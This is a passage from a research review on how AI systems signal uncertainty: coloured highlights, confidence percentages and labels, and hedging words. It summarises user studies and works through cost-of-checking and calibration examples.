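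According to the search logs, some participants put the whole comparison into their first query, so they could have accepted the tool's answer and stopped. In the groups with colours, 5 of 24 such participants asked a meaningful follow-up question in the second task, and 15 of 31 did so in the third. In the group without colours, 2 of 19 did so in each task. The colours therefore led to more checking mostly in the third task, where checking was necessary. Ratings of the tool's reliability did not differ significantly between the groups.

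But the researchers had made the colours unusually accurate. They put the true measurements into the model's hidden instructions for every query except the first one in the third task. The model therefore gave correct numbers with high probability on the other queries, but tended to give wrong ones with low probability on that first query. Anyone who asked again got the true figures. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities don't match errors this well in general. Their result is good evidence that people will act on colours that accurately mark errors and are easy to follow up, but it doesn't show how to produce such colours for an ordinary chatbot.

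### Predicting errors instead of wording

A designer can also train a program to predict which claims are false, and colour those. A probe such as SpanUQ could make these predictions. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a simpler predictor from signals recorded while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was writing. They collected 7,059 pieces of text, from single words to whole passages, out of 150 answers and had GPT-5.4 label each one with the help of web search. They then trained a statistical model to estimate the probability that sources support a piece of text. Their reading tool, U-Lens, highlights doubtful pieces, ranks them in a side panel and gives reasons for the doubt.

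Eighteen people used U-Lens on one long answer and a simpler display on another. The simpler display labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support, using scores from the same predictor as U-Lens. For each answer, participants could check five statements before passing the text to an imaginary teammate. With U-Lens, they wasted an average of 0.13 checks on statements that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the sentence labels. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in 22 minutes instead of 29.

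U-Lens helped people choose statements that contained errors, but it did not reliably help them judge the statements they checked. They judged 72.5% of these correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly every statement they checked with U-Lens contained an error, so they must have missed more than one real error in five even after checking. The study also can't show how much of the saving came from the highlights, because U-Lens combined them with the ranking and the reasons.

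### Which colours people prefer

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared styles of highlighting in two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants read a question, an answer with deliberate errors and a source text they were told to trust. They rated the plain answer first and then six marked versions. The software coloured everything on a scale from red to green, coloured only the parts with low scores, or printed a number beside each part. Each style had one version for single terms and one for whole phrases.

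The scores measured how well each part agreed with the source. In the first experiment, the researchers assigned them by hand. In the second, a program assigned them by comparing each part of the answer with the corresponding part of a correct version. Both methods made the highlights more accurate than a real detector's would be.

Participants in both experiments liked colour on every phrase best. This style also raised average trust in the AI from 2.6 to 3.3 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and from 2.8 to 3.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment found the answer easier to check with these colours than without (4.7 against 4.3), but the smaller gain in the second (5.0 against 4.8) could be due to chance.

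Do and colleagues measured trust, ease and preference, but did not test whether people found more errors or made better decisions. The rise in trust is hard to interpret because about half of the first answer was wrong. Perhaps people gave the system credit for exposing its mistakes.

Do and colleagues suggest that the colours helped people adjust their trust appropriately. Participants who had considered the answer accurate trusted the AI less after seeing the colours, while those who had noticed the errors trusted it more. But only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had considered the answer accurate. People who give an extreme first rating tend to give a more moderate second one, so some of this pattern would probably appear even if the colours had no effect.

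### What readers make of plain text

Readers also draw conclusions from unmarked words. Several programmers told Vasconcelos and colleagues that they took a lack of highlights as a sign that the code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." In the study by Mei and colleagues, a participant said of an unmarked sentence containing an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another reported reading the unmarked parts less carefully.

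Checking only the coloured spans is risky even with a good detector. If a detector as accurate as SpanUQ coloured the most doubtful fifth of spans, it would leave nearly half of the errors uncoloured, and the reader would accept them all.

The evidence that people neglect unhighlighted text comes mostly from interviews, and participants' behaviour in the programming experiment is more reassuring. With the edit model's highlights, they changed 13% of the unhighlighted tokens. Without highlights, they changed 21% of all tokens, but that figure includes the tokens that most needed correction. The paper's figures imply that they changed roughly 13% of the rest, so the highlights don't seem to have drawn attention away from the other code. However, these programmers could run tests on their code, a safeguard that someone reading a biography doesn't have.

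Highlights can also widen a reader's attention. Thirteen of the 18 people who used U-Lens said it marked details, such as a birthplace, that they would normally have assumed were right. Others worried about what it had missed. One said that without time pressure they would put extra effort into checking the unmarked parts. This extra checking reduces both the time saved and the risk of missing errors.

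Highlighting can't mark text that is missing. In the base 7 task, the edit model highlighted a single stray "0". Deleting it made the code pass every test the researchers supplied, but the code still failed on one case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people with the edit model's highlights submitted code with this fault, as did three of ten with probability highlights and two of eleven with none, so the highlights don't seem to have caused the mistake. The three with the edit model's highlights submitted sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 and 7.5 minutes in the other conditions, but the numbers are too small for a firm conclusion. Highlighting has the same limit in prose. If an answer about a medicine leaves out a dangerous interaction, every word in it may still be correct and plain. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose marking the margin where something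 is likely to be missing, though a program would first have to detect the gap.

### Green, clutter and accessibility

Colouring the reliable parts green would remove some of the ambiguity of uncoloured text, but it would also imply more strongly that those parts are correct. In the vehicle experiment, green meant only that the token probability was above 50%, so a false number with a probability of 0.95 would have been green, and a reader might reasonably take the colour as confirmation. Accuracy was only slightly higher with red and green than with red alone, so there is little evidence that green is worth this risk.

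Too many colours make a text harder to use. In the second experiment by Do and colleagues, the program marked 39 terms in an answer to a workplace question and 17 in an answer to a medical one, compared with 10 in the first experiment. Participants found the plain answer easier to check (4.8 out of 7) than the one with every term coloured (4.2) or the one with a number on every term (3.6). Colouring whole phrases avoided this drop, but one wrong term gives its entire phrase a low score, so the reader has to work out which part is wrong.

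Almost all the programmers also disliked exact numbers, because they had no time to interpret them. Some preferred a few strengths of colour, which would help them decide where to look first in a long piece of code. Several wanted to set the threshold for colouring. A stricter threshold reduces clutter, but it leaves more errors in uncoloured text, where readers may be least likely to look.

Readers with the most common forms of colour blindness have trouble telling red from green. Do and colleagues used both colours and advise designers of larger systems to change them or add shading. Lighter and darker shades of a single colour depend less on hue, although a faint pink may be invisible to someone with poor eyesight. An underline or a small symbol would help both groups. Colour also disappears when someone pastes an answer into a plain-text email, and screen readers don't normally announce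 it, so listeners need the warning in words.

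## What do readers take a percentage or a "high confidence" label to mean?

A reader can learn more from a percentage beside an answer than from a colour. If the percentage is calibrated, the reader can use it to decide whether to check the answer.

Suppose p is the chance that the answer is right, L is the cost of using a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking. Using the answer unchecked costs (1 − p) × L on average, so a check is worthwhile when

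(1 − p) × L > c

or, equivalently, when p is below 1 − c/L. If an error would cost 20 minutes and a check takes 2, the reader should check whenever p is below 0.9. An answer marked 85% has an expected cost of 3 minutes, so it deserves a check. One marked 95% has an expected cost of 1 minute and doesn't. The cutoff depends heavily on what an error would cost:

| Cost of using a wrong answer | Make a two-minute check when confidence is below |
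|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Never |
| 5 minutes | 60% |
| 20 minutes | 90% |
| 200 minutes | 99% |

A confidence of 85% may be enough for someone who is curious about Mary Anning, but not for someone engraving her dates on a plaque. With a "high confidence" label, the designer chooses one cutoff for every reader. If the label starts at 80%, a reader who needs 90% can't tell an answer scored 82% from one scored 97%. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to turn confidence into suggested actions where they can. But advice to check an answer depends on a guess about how much an error would matter to that reader.

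The rule also assumes that a check always finds the error. If checks catch only four in five errors, the expected saving falls to (1 − p) × 0.8 × L, and the cutoff in the 20-minute example drops from 90% to 87.5%. Most importantly, the rule requires the reader to understand the score as the chance that the answer is right.

### Four readings of "85%"

People don't agree on what a confidence score means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI tools weekly or daily. The interviewees saw mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a medicine's side effects, with a confidence display for each answer. One version used percentages (85% and 30%) and another used the labels "high" and "low". The interviewees understood the percentage in at least four ways. Here is what each reading would imply for an answer containing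 20 claims.

| What "85%" is taken to mean | What the reader would conclude |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | About one in seven answers with this score is wrong |
| The share of the answer that is right | 17 claims are right and three are wrong |
| How much of the answer comes from its source | 17 claims come from the source, which may itself be wrong |
| Proof that the AI has checked the answer | There is no need to check again |

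Only the first reading fits the checking rule. Someone who holds the second should look for three errors in every such answer. Someone who holds the fourth will look for none, as one interviewee explained: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between readings during a single interview.

Readers' confusion is understandable, since products use "confidence" for different measurements. Some scores measure agreement among repeated samples, and others measure how reliably software recognised printed characters. Neither matches any of the four readings.

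Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. Others found the numbers vague because nothing explained where they came from. Warren and colleagues suggest that designers should explain what a score represents and what evidence it is based on. At least one interviewee already wanted to use the score to decide "how much research I should put in myself", which is similar to how the checking rule uses it.

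A sample of eight young people can show that these readings exist but not how common they are. The researchers also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month, but asked how they check answers, not what they take a percentage to mean. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the AI provided, and seeing what other people had said about the topic. Asking the AI for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots were among the least common.

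People might still pay attention to a score if they saw one, because a confidence display is already on the screen, whereas asking for a rating takes effort and has to occur to the user first. Among respondents, 79% considered it important to know when an AI was unsure about health questions, 77% about legal ones and 59% about everyday ones. In the same survey, 39 people said they never checked answers and 14 said they always did, though self-reports can overstate how much people check.

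### An experiment with 5,151 people

Warren and colleagues then tested how confidence displays affect people's opinion of an answer. Each of 5,151 American adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a pushed block, or the dose of a blood pressure medicine. Half of the versions gave a wrong answer. The wrong medical answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

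Some participants saw only the chatbot's answer. Others also saw a confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (either 85% or 30%), a row of source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated their trust again.

On average, readers rated the accuracy of answers shown with high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those shown with low confidence at 3.62. The difference is statistically reliable in such a large sample, but it explains less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Even the low-confidence answers scored closer to "mostly accurate" (4) than to "partially accurate" (3). If readers had taken a score of 30% as the literal chance that an answer was right, they should have been much more doubtful.

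Whether an answer was right had almost exactly the same effect, with ratings of 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. Changing the displayed confidence from "low" to "high" therefore influenced people about as much as a fivefold error in a dose or a basic mistake in physics. The confidence display also affected ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. It could hardly have helped people tell them apart, because the researchers had assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answers were right.

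Readers' trust was slightly higher with labels than with percentages, by 0.13 standard deviations, but trust with either format didn't differ significantly from trust with no display. Labels may have led to more trust because "30%" is more alarming than "low", or because "85%" is less reassuring than "high", but the published averages don't distinguish between these explanations. Higher trust also doesn't show that labels are better, since half of the answers were wrong.

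The differences between types of display disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The answer's correctness then accounted for nearly half of the variation in trust. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one.

Warren and colleagues report that trust in the chatbot fell most after wrong answers shown with high confidence. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Some of this gap probably arose because people who saw high confidence trusted the chatbot more to begin with, so their trust had further to fall. But the interviews also support the finding. People said they could accept a low confidence score on a right answer, but one said that a high score on a wrong answer would probably make them stop using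 AI.

The researchers conclude that a cautious score may be safer than a generous one. However, a deliberately low score can waste readers' time. If an answer with a 95% chance of being correct has a score of 85%, the reader in the 20-minute example will spend two minutes on a check that saves one minute on average.

People rated medical answers as less accurate than answers on other topics, whichever display they saw. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence displays also had less influence on how people judged medical answers, but they found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level in the accuracy ratings.

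Participants in the experiment didn't have to act on an answer or look anything up, and they lost nothing by being wrong, so their ratings may not predict what people would do. Each saw one static image and had no chance to learn whether the display was reliable. The experiment tested only two percentages, so it can't show whether people distinguish 85% from 95%, the distinction that matters in the 20-minute example.

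Even so, it is far larger than most earlier work. The literature review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found only three studies of how AI systems communicate certainty, with an average of 151 participants. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of support for breast cancer diagnosis, also found modest effects on trust. A low confidence score reduced trust compared with no score, but a high score did not significantly increase it.

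### When the reader and the AI make the same mistakes

Even people who understand an accurate score and act on it may not make better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases with feedback, each person judged 40 more, each time making their own prediction and then choosing whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half of them saw a confidence score, which the researchers had found to be well calibrated. It was worded as the number of times out of 10 that the model is correct on people similar to the one in the record.

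This wording was hard to misread in the ways that Warren and colleagues later found, and people used the score sensibly. Those who saw it chose the AI's prediction much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who saw no score relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. The pattern held even for participants who had to decide whether to use the AI's prediction without seeing what it was.

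Yet the score did not significantly improve people's final accuracy. When the AI was confident, people had usually made the same prediction already, so trusting it more could gain them little. When the AI was unsure, the cases were hard for people too. People were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, and were right 65% of the time overall, compared with the AI's 75%. If an AI is right 55% of the time on a group of hard cases and a person is right 52% of the time, a score of 55% correctly shows that the AI is unreliable, but switching to their own guess lowers the person's accuracy.

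Zhang, Liao and Bellamy also had some participants work with a version of the AI that lacked marital status, the most informative item in the record. These participants had that information and knew the AI did not, but this made no significant difference to how much they relied on the AI. With only nine people in each of the eight versions of the experiment, a modest improvement in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

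How much a person can add to an AI's accuracy depends on how often both are wrong about the same question. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the person is right 65% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 9% of questions (0.25 × 0.35). Someone who always knew which of them to believe could then reach about 91%. But if the person is wrong on every question the AI gets wrong, even always choosing the better answer can't raise accuracy above 75%.

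*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reported better results on questions chosen so that people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI alone 84%, and people who saw the AI's recommendation with a calibrated confidence score 89%. People with the AI also did better than either alone on the other two tasks.

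The relative gain over people working alone was much larger for logic questions (20%) than for book reviews (2%). Bansal and colleagues found fewer book reviews than logic questions that only people or only the AI could judge easily, which helps explain the difference. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* reports that when people and machines combine predictions in image classification tasks, a person may gain more from a less accurate machine than from a second person.

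The experiment can't show how much the confidence score contributed, because nobody saw the AI's recommendation without it. The recommendation alone might have produced most of the gain. Participants also learned after every question whether they had been right, which could have taught them when to trust the AI.

People may have less to correct with more recent models. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions covering general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. For each question, a program used calibrated confidence scores to choose between the AI's answer and the most common human answer.

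| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People's most common answer | 49.9% |
| AI alone | 68.9% |
| Program choosing between them | 69.3% |

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it could have added about nine percentage points. The program added 0.4, a gain too small for the study to measure reliably. Xu and colleagues found that the AI's confidence was similar whether its answer was right or wrong. On questions about deception, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC about 0.5). The participants were lay people, and specialists might have corrected more of the AI's errors on the expert questions.

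These results matter less for a reader who can look up the answer. In the experiments with income predictions and reviews, people who rejected the AI's advice could rely only on their own judgment. Someone who doubts a date can consult an encyclopedia, which may be right where both the reader and the AI are wrong. A score can therefore help readers decide when to check an answer, even if it doesn't help them decide when to overrule the AI.

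### A calibrated score and the reader's own opinion

Readers often have some idea of the answer before they see the AI's confidence, and that idea affects whether they accept what the AI says. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people's odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation fell by about 42% for each extra point of confidence in their own first answer. Calibration does not account for the reader's opinion, so a score of 80% can be right on average across all readers but wrong for those who doubt the AI's answer.

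If a decision depends only on a calibrated score, a fixed cutoff is the best policy, as in the checking rule. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved that this can fail when the person also uses their own confidence. In the following invented example, a reader has to accept or reject 200 answers, and accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one.

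| Score shown | Reader's own opinion | Answers | Right | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Doubtful | 50 | 30 | Accept |
| 60% | Fairly sure | 50 | 30 | Accept |
| 80% | Doubtful | 20 | 8 | Reject |
| 80% | Fairly sure | 80 | 72 | Accept |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 100 answers marked 60% are right and 80 of the 100 marked 80% are right. The reader's opinion is also informative, because 102 of the 130 answers they feel sure about are right, compared with 38 of the 70 they doubt. But when the reader doubts an answer, they should accept it if it is marked 60% and reject it if it is marked 80%. This could happen if they doubt the 60% answers only because the subject is obscure, which the score already reflects, but doubt the 80% answers because of local knowledge that the model lacks.

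Few readers would think to trust a lower score more than a higher one. A reader who trusts higher scores at least as much as lower ones can make at most 140 correct decisions, by accepting everything. The best policy, which trusts the lower score more, leads to 144.

The theorem states that there are infinitely many situations of this kind, in which the score is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative, but no policy that gives more trust to higher confidence is optimal. It rests on several assumptions:

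- The outcome and the decision each have two possible values, such as right or wrong and accept or reject.
- The person wants the best average result and gains more when the decision matches the outcome.
- The person forms their own opinion before seeing the score, and their confidence has a limited number of levels.
- A rational person who would accept an answer would still accept it if the AI's confidence or their own were higher.

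The last assumption is the most debatable, because a person who had the table could rationally follow the best policy. But Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that people are unlikely to discover such a policy for themselves. The theorem doesn't show how common these situations are or how large the losses are. In the example, the loss is only four decisions in 200.

Their remedy is a property they call human alignment, which requires that the chance of the answer being right never fall when the AI's confidence, the person's confidence or both rise. They prove that a sensible policy can then be optimal, or close to optimal if the property holds approximately. One way to achieve human alignment is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, instead of showing both readers 80%, the software would show 40% to the doubtful one and 90% to the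 one who is fairly sure, and both could then use an ordinary cutoff of 50%. But the software would first have to ask for the reader's opinion, and the developer would need records of how often similar readers had been right.

The first evidence came from existing records of 471 people who made predictions in four tasks with AI advice. People raised their confidence in line with the AI's, as the theorem assumes. With the AI's help, they outperformed the AI alone in only one task, recognising American cities in photographs, which also had the best alignment. The worst alignment was in predicting income from census data, a task much like the one Zhang, Liao and Bellamy used. This evidence is weak because there were only four tasks and they differed in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution.

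Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then ran a controlled test with 703 people (*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, 2025). Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random was red or black. They were then shown the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. In three groups the AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers varied its alignment by biasing which cards the players saw.

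Players who first guessed the less likely colour switched to the more likely one more often in the two groups with good alignment, by at least 15 percentage points. However, these groups had also seen different samples of cards, so alignment was not the only difference between them. A fourth group provides a better test, because its players saw cards chosen in the same way as the group with the worst alignment, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's scores to match players' own confidence. The improvement was only about two percentage points. The evidence for it was strong among players who had first guessed the more likely colour and weak among the rest.

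Alignment may also make it easier to learn how to use a score. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that with perfect alignment, a person needs only one cutoff for each level of their own confidence. Someone with three levels of confidence who sees ten possible scores would learn three cutoffs instead of judging 30 combinations separately. In general, the losses during learning can grow in proportion to √(H × B × T), where H is the number of levels of human confidence, B the number of possible AI scores and T the number of decisions. With perfect alignment, the paper's algorithm keeps these losses to about √(H × T × log T), which does not depend on the number of AI scores.

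This result applies to an algorithm that learns the right answer after every decision, but chatbot users rarely get such feedback. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that, as people used an AI, their own confidence moved towards the confidence it displayed, and that some people became overconfident and rejected correct advice more often. A score calibrated to readers' earlier opinions might therefore need recalibrating later.

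Combining two probability estimates is difficult even when both are perfectly calibrated. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers fixed rules for turning two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, such as averaging them or believing the more confident party. Unless a rule almost always follows the same party, it will be less accurate than the least accurate party in some situations. This problem can be avoided by using records of how often each party is right when they disagree to decide which one to believe.

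The exception is complete certainty, because it is always safe to follow a calibrated person who gives a claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party normally decide and the other correct only obvious errors. A reader who knows for certain that Mary Anning died in 1847 can reject 1851 whether the score beside it is 55% or 95%.

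## How do readers interpret hedging words?

A hedge is part of the sentence, so it is less likely than colour coding to be lost when the text is copied, but it doesn't state a probability. If a chatbot writes that Mary Anning "probably" died in 1851, one reader may take that as a 55% chance and another as 95%.

### The numbers people attach to words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives hedging words official meanings. In its 2007 report, "likely" meant a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "very unlikely" below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understood the words this way. They showed 223 people 13 sentences based on the report. For each sentence, participants gave the probability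 they thought the report's authors intended, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

A quarter of the participants put "very likely" below 70%. Among those who saw no numbers in the text, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Some sentences contained double negatives (something was very unlikely not to happen), which may have added to the confusion. But readers also interpreted the positive phrases as closer to 50% than intended. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* lists two later studies with the same pattern.

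The estimates varied widely from person to person, but each person tended to give similar numbers whenever the same word appeared. Age, sex and attitudes to climate change did not explain the differences. A research review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes the same pattern, in which one reader may consistently take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%. It also cites studies in which one person's reading of a word changed with the context. Budescu and colleagues warn of an "illusion of communication", because people assume that others understand these words as they do.

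Official definitions differ too. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% at EFSA, 66–100% at the IPCC and 60–90% at NATO. A language model learns from texts by all these organisations and from many more by people who never defined the word.

### Printing a range beside the word

The simplest remedy for misread hedging words is to put a numeric range beside each one, as in "likely (66–90%)". Budescu and colleagues compared this format with words alone and with words plus a button that opened the IPCC's table of definitions. When the text included ranges, 41% of people's best estimates fell outside the IPCC's definition, compared with 53% when it didn't.

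The ranges also made people's interpretations more precise. The gap between the lowest and highest values that a typical person accepted for "very likely" shrank from 26 percentage points to 16, and for "likely" from 30 to 23. One group saw ranges only five or ten points wide and accepted an 11-point range for "very likely", compared with 23 points for people who saw the official range. Budescu (2016) therefore proposed to the IPCC that authors print a narrower range, such as "Likely (65%–75%)", when the evidence justifies it.

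Surprisingly, 41% of estimates still fell outside a range printed next to the word. A later survey in 24 countries had a similar result. Fordham University reports that most readers took "very likely" to mean about 70%, and that adding numbers doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme phrases. Even then, only 40% of people gave figures that matched the official definitions. David Budescu told the news site SciDev.Net that some people may have let their own opinion of the event influence their estimate.

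The IPCC's definitions may be part of the reason readers misinterpret its hedging words. "Likely" covers everything above 66%, including the range above 90% that is also called "very likely", so a reader can't tell whether "likely" was meant to stop at 90%. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem because it used the US intelligence agencies' definitions, which don't overlap. Its 924 participants read statements from intelligence reports in one of four formats: words alone, words with a range in brackets, words with a range shown on hover, or words with a link to a table.

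The agreement score for each statement was the overlap between the reader's range and the official one, divided by the total span the two ranges covered. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the overlap was 10 points out of 19, or 53%. The average score was 32% for words alone and 66% for words followed by the range in brackets. The hover text and the table improved agreement much less.

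Many readers probably never saw the hidden definitions. In a pilot study by Wintle and colleagues, only 4 of 12 people noticed the hover text. In an earlier climate study they cite, participants opened the table of definitions only one time in eight. Explaining a chatbot's hedges on a help page would probably work no better. Putting a range in the sentence itself is more promising, but none of these experiments used AI-written text.

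### Do models mean what readers understand?

A reader who knows what people mean by "very likely" may still misjudge a model that uses it differently. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used earlier psychological studies to collect the numbers people attach to 115 such phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then prompted language models to use similar phrases in their answers.

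A program searched for the values, one for each phrase, that best predicted which answers were right. If an answer contained two phrases, the program averaged their values. Here are some results for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on a set of science questions.

| Phrase | Value people give it | Value that best fits GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
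| Sure | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The last column shows how useful each phrase was as a sign of a correct answer, not what GPT-4o would reply if asked what "very likely" means. The exact values may also be unreliable. A value of zero for "likely" is hard to take literally, and the identical values (0.355) for "very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" suggest that the program had few examples of each. It learned from only 300 questions in each set.

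A stronger test is whether the phrases, read in their ordinary sense, separate right answers from wrong ones. Using the values people assign to the phrases, Duan and colleagues found that they did this better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, meaning that more confident wording tended to accompany wrong answers. Fitting the values to the model raised the AUROC to about 0.6. The phrases therefore carried some information, but a reader who took them at face value would have missed it or even drawn the opposite conclusion.

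A model's hedge could mislead because the model misestimates its own confidence or because the phrase it chooses doesn't match that confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) isolated the second problem by giving models the probabilities. Nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, received simulated predictions about events such as floods and had to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain".

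The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same prediction again, but they often used a stronger phrase for a lower probability than for a higher one. They were worse at describing how certain a prediction was than how likely the event was. In the main test, the models had to work out the probability from 100 sample values. The errors remained when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues supplied the summary figures directly, so at least some of them arose in the choice of words. However, most of the nine models were small, and the scoring penalised a model for leaving any of the seven phrases unused, even if it used the others sensibly.

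### Differences between languages

Readers of different languages may also draw different conclusions from a model's hedges. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) studied hedged answers that GPT-5 mini wrote in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, at four levels of confidence. Up to ten native speakers of each language read 80 of these answers and gave a lower and upper limit for how likely the AI seemed to think each answer was right.

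The average lower and upper limits were 39% and 61% in English, 34% and 60% in Japanese, and 47% and 69% in Italian. The languages differed most at the extremes and least on moderate hedges. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest hedges than speakers of the other five languages did, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest statements. Within each language, the range one reader had in mind for a single phrase was typically 22 to 29 points wide.

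GPT-5 mini wrote the hedges separately in each language, so its weakest Italian phrases may have been stronger than its weakest Japanese ones. These results therefore don't show that Italians and Japanese people would disagree about the same phrase. Whether the difference comes from the phrases or the readers, the level of doubt that reaches a chatbot user depends on the language. But the cause matters to developers, who could correct the model's phrasing much more easily than readers' habits.

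The study may also understate how much readers disagree. Terranova and colleagues excluded people who put the lower limit for a high-certainty phrase below 40%, or the upper limit for a low-certainty phrase above 60%. Some of those people were probably careless, but others may have had unusual interpretations. The rule removed three of the ten Hindi speakers, two of the ten Chinese speakers, one Japanese speaker, and nobody from the other four language groups.

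Across 23 small and medium-sized open models, and averaged over several ways of measuring confidence, the models' confidence was significantly better calibrated in English than in every other language tested except French.

### "I'm not sure, but" and "It's not clear, but"

A hedge can help readers who couldn't say what probability it implies, if it prompts them to check the answer when they need to. In their medical experiment, Kim and colleagues tested two kinds of hedge, using real answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023. To make the hedged versions, they replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", or an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", and left the rest of the answer unchanged.

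| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 104 | 92 | 94 |
| Agreement with the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Accuracy, all questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |
| Time per question | 1.57 min | 2.13 min | 2.10 min | 2.03 min |
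| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | n/a | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI and their confidence in its answers, and significantly raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, none of them significant. The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't prove that first-person wording works better. Neither kind of hedge significantly changed the average time per question.

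The improvement came almost entirely from questions the AI got wrong. On those questions, people who saw plain answers were 32 points less accurate than people who had no AI. First-person hedges narrowed that gap by about 15 points, so people who saw hedged answers still did much worse than people without AI.

The overall gain depends on how often the AI is wrong, which here was on half of the questions. If an AI were right 95% of the time and its hedges had the same effect on people who read its wrong answers, overall accuracy would rise by only about 0.7 points.

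For each person, the researchers randomly chose four of the eight answers to hedge, regardless of whether they were right. Nothing else about the answers changed, so the hedges must have caused the difference between the groups. The experiment can't show how much people would gain from accurate hedges, because these hedges contained no information about which answers to doubt. Testing that would require hedges that appear mostly on wrong answers.

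The warnings probably improved accuracy, even though they were random, because participants could look things up. Checking gives people a chance to correct a wrong answer and usually doesn't lead them to abandon a right one. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. One participant wrote, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google." But these are self-reports, and the groups as a whole didn't differ significantly in the sources they used.

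The gain in accuracy appears only in the comparison between groups. Within the first-person group, people were right on 75.7% of questions with hedged answers and 73.6% of those with unhedged answers, which is not a significant difference. One reason is that hedges also made people reject some right answers. Another appears when the wrong answers are split up:

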